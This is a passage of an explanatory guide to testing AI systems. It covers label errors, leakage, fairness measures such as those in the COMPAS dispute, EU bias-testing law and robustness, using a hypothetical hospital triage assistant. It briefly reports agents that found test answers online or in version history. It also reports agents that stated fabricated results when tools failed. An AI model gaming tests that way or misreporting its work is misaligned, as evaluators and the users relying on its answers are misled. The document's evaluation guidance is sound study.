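Cuadron and colleagues flagged 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench. In one, the answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy forbids this when the customer does not want to change or cancel the booking. An agent that followed the policy failed. Kirgis and colleagues, who did their audit before learning of the other audit, flagged 25 tasks: nine with answers that broke the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions and eight with database or grading errors. When they removed these, the share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

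Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of removing them, and GPT-5's average score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. They also rewrote requests that had left out necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to charge, so some of the increase may come from clearer instructions.

A few wrong labels matter most when the important cases are rare. If ten of the assistant's 16 misses were really routine messages that the nurses had mislabelled, its true sensitivity would be 184 out of 190, or 97%. If instead the nurses and the assistant had both overlooked another ten urgent messages, it would be 184 out of 210, or 88%. Ten wrong labels, 0.5% of the total, can shift the result by about as much as chance can.

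Rechecking only the messages on which the assistant and the nurses disagree would uncover the first kind of error but not the second, so the corrections could only raise the score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has a related limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got marked wrong, and it acknowledges that the error rate across the whole benchmark has not been measured. Measuring that rate would require rechecking randomly chosen labels.

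Experts sometimes disagree about what the label means. Dutta and colleagues scored the same sepsis model against three established definitions of the disease, and its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

### Leaks and unrepresentative samples

A test leaks when the system has access to the answers. Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which can include published test questions and their solutions. A model that reproduces a memorized solution hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. Agents can also look up answers during the test, on GAIA and on other tests. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found solutions to hacking puzzles on blogs, and coding agents that found the repaired code in a project's version history.

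The hospital's messages are private, but the assistant's supplier may have trained it on older messages from the same patients, some of them about the same illness. To prevent this kind of leak, testers can use only messages from patients who do not appear in the training data, sent after those data were collected. If the assistant scores much lower on new messages than on old ones, a leak is one likely reason.

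Even a properly run test can mislead if its patients differ from those the model will be used on. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the Epic model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a cut-off of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore miss far more cases than it expected or get too many alerts to handle.

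Exclusions can also make a sample unrepresentative. The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

### A sepsis model and a screening trial

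Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers had adequately tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 cases that doctors had not treated in time. Its accuracy was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

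Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the AUC in the outside test was 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to the labels. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a doctor responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The outside researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the second version did better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, though at 60% sensitivity only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct.

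A Swedish trial of breast screening provides much stronger evidence. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Because assignment was random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result.

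The researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years of a clear scan. Without that follow-up, they would not have known how many cancers the screening had missed, and their sensitivity figures would have been too high.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

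The two sensitivity intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison of the groups suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers found between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support must not raise the rate by more than 20%. The result met that condition, but they could not conclude that AI lowered the rate. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

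The trial measured radiologists working with an AI system, so its figures do not show how well the system would do alone. Both groups would have failed a 90% sensitivity threshold, but the AI-supported group found a larger share of the cancers, which shows the value of comparing a new system with current practice. Likewise, the hospital should find out what share of urgent messages its nurses catch now before it rejects an assistant that catches 88% of them.

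## Fairness: whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

The assistant's 92% sensitivity in the performance test is an average over all patients. Suppose that 160 of the 200 urgent messages came from fluent writers and 40 from patients writing in a second language. Suppose also that the assistant caught 150 of the 160 (93.75%) but only 34 of the 40 (85%). The hospital would have to find out whether this gap is real and, if so, whether it is acceptable.

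In a fairness test, the tester chooses the groups and the harm at issue, chooses a fairness measure, collects enough cases from each group, compares the groups, and applies a decision rule written down in advance. Researchers disagree mostly about which measure to choose.

### Choosing the groups and the harm

A hospital could divide its patients in hundreds of ways, so it makes sense to start with groups that discrimination law protects and groups for whom there is a specific reason to expect more errors. People writing in a second language are an obvious choice for a system that reads text.

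The harm an error causes depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Flagging a patient's message as urgent helps the patient, so the main concern is missing an urgent message. In a criminal court, a high-risk flag can mean a longer sentence, so the worst error for a defendant is a false alarm. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support, so a high score there may be a benefit.

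Hiding the group from the system, as developers sometimes do to avoid this problem, fails because other features usually reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain this flaw in "fairness through unawareness" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, the assistant can infer a patient's first language if the spelling and word order reveal it.

### Four measures and the moral claims behind them

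Fairness measures relate the truth about a case, the system's verdict or score, and the person's group. Two error rates come up repeatedly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the system flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that it misses, which equals 100% minus the sensitivity.

| Measure | What must be the same in every group | Moral claim |
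|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | The groups deserve the outcome equally, whatever the truth about their members |
| Equal opportunity | The sensitivity | People who qualify for a benefit should have the same chance of getting it |
| Equalized odds | The sensitivity and the false positive rate | People in the same true condition should face the same risk of a mistake |
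| Calibration within groups | The share of positive cases at each score, which must match the score | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |

Demographic parity is the easiest to check because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *Philosophy*, an online teaching text on fairness measures, gives the example of a rule that men and women be hired at equal rates. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions.

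This test would work poorly for the hospital. If second-language patients tend to write only when they are seriously ill, a larger share of their messages is urgent, and even a perfect assistant would fail. Hardt and colleagues add that a careless system can pass. For example, a bank could lend to reliable borrowers in one group and to randomly chosen people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched.

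Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity to avoid both faults. A perfect system always meets these requirements, while one that works well only for the majority does not. Equal opportunity is the weaker requirement because it applies only to people who should receive the favourable result, such as borrowers who would repay. For the hospital, it means the system must catch the same share of urgent messages in both groups.

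Calibration within groups applies the calibration check from performance testing to each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason for this. If a score of 70% meant a real risk of 70% in one group and 50% in the other, a nurse who knew this would have an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently depending on their group.

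When a system outputs only yes or no, the matching requirement is predictive parity, meaning equal precision (also called positive predictive value, or PPV) in every group.

### Why the measures conflict

A system usually can't meet all of these requirements, for arithmetic reasons, even though they all sound reasonable. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who are truly positive.

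1. The group has pN positive people, and the system catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others, by the definition of precision. The number of false alarms is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative.

N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova uses:

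FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
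| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the second. If the system were good enough, a developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% while still catching 400 people. The system would then raise only 25 false alarms in that group. But its precision there would rise to 94%, compared with 80% in the second group, so flags would no longer be equally reliable for both.

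Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions: truly positive people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must truly negative people. A short argument shows why the three conflict. Call the two averages x and y. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or equivalently y = p × (1 − x + y)

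The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the second equation can hold for both only when 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so the system predicts every case perfectly.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three only when one of those exceptions is nearly true. Their result applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of experts would face the same limit.

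The conflict still allows a choice of which measures to equalize. In the table above, both groups have equal opportunity and equal precision, and only the false positive rates differ. A hospital might accept that result because a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it would be much harder to defend in a court.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores people from 1 to 10 using their answers to a questionnaire, and it does not use race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk and gives the numbers used to calculate these rates.

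| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk.

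Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it by citing the last row of the table. A higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, so the program met the standard of predictive parity. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates and of inflating the false positives by grouping medium scores with high ones.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with black defendants three times as likely to be wrongly rated high risk. On base rates, it cites a statistical model in which black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending.

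In ProPublica's own counts, 63% of black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one. ProPublica was therefore wrong to argue, in one of its replies, that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. It relied on the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. This ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, so a higher score was stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants. But black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending, which more than offset this difference.

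The identity shows how much of the gap in false positives the base rates can explain. If white defendants had had the same precision and false negative rate as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that a program with equal precision would produce unequal errors here. But the actual rate for white defendants was 23%, partly because COMPAS missed nearly half of the white defendants who reoffended, which the difference in base rates did not make inevitable.

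Unequal error rates also have consequences when precision is equal. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who did not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is then the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties were 0 and 60 days in jail, the COMPAS figures would mean an average of about 13 more days for black defendants who did not reoffend than for white defendants who did not.

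Philosophers still disagree about which measure matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of these measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for black and white defendants may be badly calibrated for other groups the same people belong to, such as young men.

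Other philosophers judge a system by how it treats people who are already disadvantaged. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without placing an unreasonable burden on everyone else. This standard is useful for the hospital because it focuses on whether the accuracy gap can reasonably be reduced. If adding more second-language messages to the training data would close most of the gap, leaving it open is hard to justify.

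### Labels that are themselves biased

The COMPAS measures all count an arrest as proof of reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the base rates and every comparison built on them are wrong. A 2013 study that ProPublica cites raised this possibility for another risk score.

The hospital's labels could have the same fault. If nurses took chest pain less seriously when a patient described it in broken English, they would label some urgent messages routine. The assistant would learn to do the same, and the test would count its mistakes as correct. NIST distinguishes statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples, from biases in human judgment and in institutions. Comparing error rates detects statistical bias better than it detects the others. The hospital could hide the patient's name and have a professional rewrite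 the message in fluent English before the nurses label it, or check the labels against what later happened to the patient.

### How many cases each group needs

With suitable labels and equal opportunity as its measure, the hospital can return to its gap of 8.75 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval for a difference between two shares is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

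With 150 of 160 for fluent writers and 34 of 40 for second-language writers, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +20 points, so the assistant could be slightly better for second-language writers or much worse. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group with only 40 urgent messages, so adding more messages from fluent writers would barely narrow the interval.

Testers should work out the number of cases before they begin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size (80% power), each group needs about

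n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For sensitivities of 93.75% and 85%, that is about 190 urgent messages per group. In the original sample, only 40 of 2,000 messages (2%) were urgent and from second-language writers, so a random sample would need about 9,500 messages to include 190 of them.

Oversampling the smaller group requires much less labelling. If one message in ten is urgent in both groups, the hospital could draw 1,900 messages from each and label 3,800 in total. It must then weight the groups by their real shares when it calculates the overall sensitivity, because second-language writers would make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the patients.

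Failing to find a gap is not evidence that there is none. The first test did not establish a difference, but its results were compatible with a gap of 20 points. A better rule sets the largest gap the hospital will accept and requires the whole interval to stay below it. If the limit is 5 points and the assistant's true catch rate is 92% in both groups, the test needs about 460 urgent messages per group to give the assistant an 80% chance of passing.

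Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If a tester makes ten independent comparisons where no real differences exist, at least one has about a 40% chance of looking significant at the usual 5% level. The hospital should name its main comparisons in advance and treat a surprising result in any other comparison as a reason to run a new test.

### Paired tests

Comparing error rates can show that a gap exists without explaining it. Hardt and colleagues show that different causes can produce identical statistics, so no test based only on groups, verdicts and true outcomes can distinguish those causes. For example, an assistant might make more errors for one group because it reacts to foreign names or because it misreads unusual grammar. A new instruction might fix the first problem, while the second probably needs better training data.

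Paired tests can separate such causes. The tester copies a message, changes only a name or another group marker, and runs both versions. A paired test needs no answer key, and it needs far fewer cases than a comparison between different people because everything else about the patient stays the same.

Only the pairs with different verdicts show the direction of a bias. Suppose the hospital runs 500 pairs and the verdict changes in 24. In 18 of these, the assistant marks the message urgent under the familiar name and routine under the foreign one, and in six it does the reverse. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The tester should also run some messages twice without changing anything, to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

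Two audits from 2025 used this design on language models. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no social description, and the other 31 labelled the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality or similar characteristics. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

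Labelling patients as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ made the models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having high incomes. Unnecessary psychiatric referrals and invasive procedures can also do harm, and a test that counted only missed care would have overlooked them.

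In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied bias in language models' hiring decisions. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove this bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A tester would have missed this by checking only for bias in the opposite direction, or by using a shorter prompt than the employer's.

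Both audits tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the results may not apply to current models. The hospital can reuse the design with its own instructions and messages.

Passing a paired test doesn't show that the assistant is fair, though. Names can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, and some markers should change the answer, since abdominal pain can mean something different in a pregnant patient. Changing a name also leaves the grammar unchanged, so the assistant could pass every pair and still miss urgent messages from real second-language patients, which is why the hospital needs both kinds of test.

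### EU law on using sensitive data to detect bias

Testers can't compare groups unless they know who belongs to each one. European data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. The hospital's messages contain health data, and a patient's first language may indicate ethnic origin.

In July 2026, the EU changed its rule on using special categories of data to test for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act previously let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems are those for which the Act sets the strictest duties, and providers are the companies that develop them or put them on the market.

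A new Article 4a replaces that rule and extends the permission to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to providers of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and tools outside the high-risk category can exclude people from public services. The hospital may therefore be able to use the permission itself, whether or not its assistant counts as high-risk.

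The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The text that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
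- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data could not replace it.

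The first condition gives the hospital a reason to start with paired tests on invented messages, which need no patient data. If it then wants to compare real miss rates, it can explain that invented messages cannot be used to measure them. The access condition seems to prevent the hospital from simply sending the data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule may also force it to collect group data again when the supplier updates the model and the hospital has to repeat the fairness test.

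The new rule has been in force since 27 July 2026, but it creates no duty to test for bias for deployers or for systems outside the high-risk category. Providers of high-risk systems have such a duty under another article, but the same regulation postpones it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. EDRi also criticises the regulation for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. According to the preamble, the old conditions still apply, but many more organisations can now rely on them, and regulators will have more organisations to supervise.

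## Robustness: whether results hold when conditions change

Robustness tests use the same method as a paired fairness test, which changes only the patient's name in a message. The tester runs the assistant under ordinary conditions to get a baseline, changes one condition, runs it again and compares the results. Robustness tests cover accidental changes, such as a blurred scan, an unusual description of chest pain, or a booking system that stops responding.

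The comparison supports a conclusion only about the condition that changed. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a review of 74 earlier works, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain that a robustness claim has to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the passing score, and the condition. For example, a hospital can test the claim that "the assistant still catches 90% of urgent messages when staff scan letters at half the usual resolution", but "the assistant copes with poor scans" is too vague to test.

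### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example at the hospital | Can testers reuse the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | A crooked or blurred scan | Yes |
| Rewording | The same symptoms in more casual language | Yes |
| New site or population | A new children's ward | Usually not |
| Tool or network fault | The appointment database times out | Yes |
| Drift | Patients' messages change over several months | No |

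Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made testing with corrupted images standard practice in 2019, when they released ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. D'Amour and colleagues used its images in their random-seed experiment. The graded levels show how quickly accuracy falls as the damage worsens. A hospital could similarly blur a letter a little more each time until the assistant misreads it.

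Staff can easily test an AI system with a new scanner by rescanning the same letters. Testing it for use in a children's ward is harder, because the hospital needs new messages and new labels. The correct answers may also change, since a fever that is routine in an adult can be urgent in a newborn.

To test how an agent handles tool faults, testers put a program between the agent and its tools. *AgentCheck*, by Mazumder and Lia (2026), records every tool response during a normal run, then reruns the agent with one response altered. It replays the recorded responses to matching calls, so the altered response is the only difference between the runs until the agent takes a different path.

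### Testing without a correct answer

Metamorphic testing checks the relation between two outputs, so it can find errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. As Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe it, the tester changes an input in a known way and predicts how the change should affect the output. This prediction, called the metamorphic relation, may require the output to stay the same or to move in a certain direction. For example, a model that predicts age at death should give a lower age if the tester increases the number of cigarettes smoked.

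The hospital could use both kinds. Moving a polite greeting from the start of a message to the end should not change the verdict, and adding "and now I can't feel my left arm" should never change it from urgent to routine. The method is also useful for summaries of long medical histories. If a tester adds a page of parking receipts to the file, the summary should still list the same medicines.

If the outputs break a correct relation, at least one of them is wrong. But an assistant that marks every message routine would always satisfy both of the hospital's relations for verdicts, so these tests can't replace a labelled test set. The relation can also be wrong. A tester might assume that mentioning a common painkiller never makes a message more urgent, which is false for some patients on blood thinners. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues recommend having experts review the relations first.

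*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to agents. The milder changes swap synonyms, alter date formats and reorder a request's conditions, while the stronger ones add distracting details or correct the request midway. It also combines these changes with tool faults, which could expose an agent that can handle either problem alone but not both together.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the hospital rewrites the 200 urgent messages from its performance test in more casual language, keeping every symptom. The assistant caught 184 of the originals but catches only 168 of the new versions. These results are invented, like the others for the assistant.

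| | Caught after rewording | Missed after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 162 | 22 | 184 |
| Missed before | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The ratio of disturbed to baseline performance is 168/184, or 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues use this kind of ratio for agents and cap it at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for improving under disturbance. The ratio does not show how good the baseline was. An assistant that fell from 50% to 45.5% would also score 0.91.

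The flip rate is the share of cases in which the result changes. Here the assistant missed 22 messages it had previously caught and caught 6 it had previously missed, so the rate is 28 out of 200, or 14%. Sensitivity fell by only 8 percentage points, from 92% to 84%, because the 6 newly caught messages offset some of the 22 newly missed ones.

Testers calculate the worst case in two ways. The first is the lowest score under any single disturbance. If the assistant also caught 180 of the 200 messages with crooked scans and 150 with blurred ones, its worst score would be 75%, although its average across the three disturbances would be 83%. The second is the share of cases that the assistant gets right in every version. It got 162 of the 200 messages, or 81%, right in both the original and reworded versions.

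The hospital should also compare the new score with its acceptance threshold of 90% sensitivity. The 95% Wilson interval for 168 out of 200 is about 78% to 88%, so the assistant falls short of the threshold on the reworded messages.

### Why testers should compare the same cases

Like the paired fairness test, McNemar's test uses only the cases whose result changed. If rewording had no overall effect, the 28 changes should split roughly evenly between losses and gains. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

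(b − c)²/(b + c) = (22 − 6)²/28 = 9.1

If rewording had no effect, a value this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. This figure is an approximation. When few results change, it is safer to use the exact probabilities of a fair coin, which give 0.4% here.

Using the same messages also reduces the number the hospital has to label. Suppose it used different messages for the ordinary and casual versions. By the formula from the fairness test, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 84% would require about 255 urgent messages in each group, or 510 in total. For a paired test, the approximate number is

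n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²)/(b − c)²

where b and c are now shares of all the messages. With b = 0.11 and c = 0.03, the hospital needs about 164 messages, a third as many, although it has to run each one twice. Some messages are hard in any wording. With separate samples, one group may contain more of the hard messages by chance, and the tester needs extra cases to outweigh this. A paired test compares each message with itself, so the problem doesn't arise.

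The calculation counts each message once because five rewordings of the same message, like five repeated runs, are not five independent cases. As in the fairness test, the tester should also run the original messages twice to see how many results change even without rewording.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same set of random seeds for every system it compares, so that they all face matched tool faults.

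### Language models under rewording

Recent experiments found that rewording questions changed many of a model's answers even when its overall accuracy changed only slightly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models several wordings of the same factual and mathematical questions. They used automatic checks to remove rewordings that changed the meaning, and human reviewers agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers.

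Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, a model's most common result across all the wordings differed from its result on the original wording. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark whether scored on the original wording or on its most common result, even though the two results differed on 23% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 models on that benchmark, they differed on 9%. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were more stable, as were models that reasoned at length before answering.

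*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested medical triage by asking models and doctors whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see someone, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). Rewriting the patient's description in more emotional or colloquial language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points.

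Part of that fall could reflect rewrites that changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while doctors gained 0.8, averaged over four kinds of rewrite (two of tone and two of gender). This is better evidence that the models reacted to wording that doctors ignored. All five models tested date from before 2026, so newer ones may do better.

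The developer's instructions can matter as much as the user's words. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, then reworded the model's instructions in three ways and relabelled 1,000 tasks. The new labels matched the old ones for 84% to 89% of tasks, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels of exposure. The hospital should therefore rerun its tests whenever it edits the assistant's instructions.

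Not every test finds an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and found no reliable shift in four models' choices. But it compared overall rates, so opposite changes in individual choices could have cancelled out.

### Agents when tools fail

When a tool fails, an agent may report the problem, find another way to do the task, or give a wrong answer without mentioning the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They planned one of nine kinds of fault in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the correct answer, and 6% to 26% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

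| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Access denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and an agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. Unlike an error message, an incomplete table looks like a normal result. When the fault produced incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs. With a monitor that compared the agent's answers with what its tools returned, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

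A database that returns only the morning's appointments may therefore be more dangerous for the hospital than one that is down, because the assistant could book two patients into the same afternoon slot. Mazumder and Lia also found that silent faults are harder to fix. When they made their weakest agent retry, its success rate after timeouts rose from as low as 30% to 100%, but it still passed only three or four of ten cases with out-of-date data.

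The results depend heavily on how severe the faults are. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults that were mostly permanent cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. But most agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when a fifth of tool calls went wrong. This is probably partly because the models differed and partly because an agent can often get past an occasional fault by trying again. A hospital should take its fault rates from its own system logs.

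### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Testing checks individual inputs, but formal verification can prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a defined region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Researchers most often study a property called local robustness. For an image that the network classifies correctly, a proof of local robustness shows that the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original. For example, ε might allow each pixel's brightness to change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

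Many verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1. Two units each pass x on unchanged, and the network subtracts one output from the other and adds 0.1. The result is always 0.1. But a verifier that tracks only each unit's range, from 0 to 1, calculates that the result lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so it cannot prove that the result is positive.

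The verifier can divide the range of x into 20 pieces, each 0.05 wide. Within each piece, the two units can differ by at most 0.05, so the result is at least 0.05, which completes the proof. With 30 inputs, dividing every range this way would produce 20³⁰ combinations. Practical verifiers choose their divisions much more carefully, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that for some networks, any method that always reaches an answer takes time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Faster methods sometimes stop without an answer.

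ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. A companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is still a draft.

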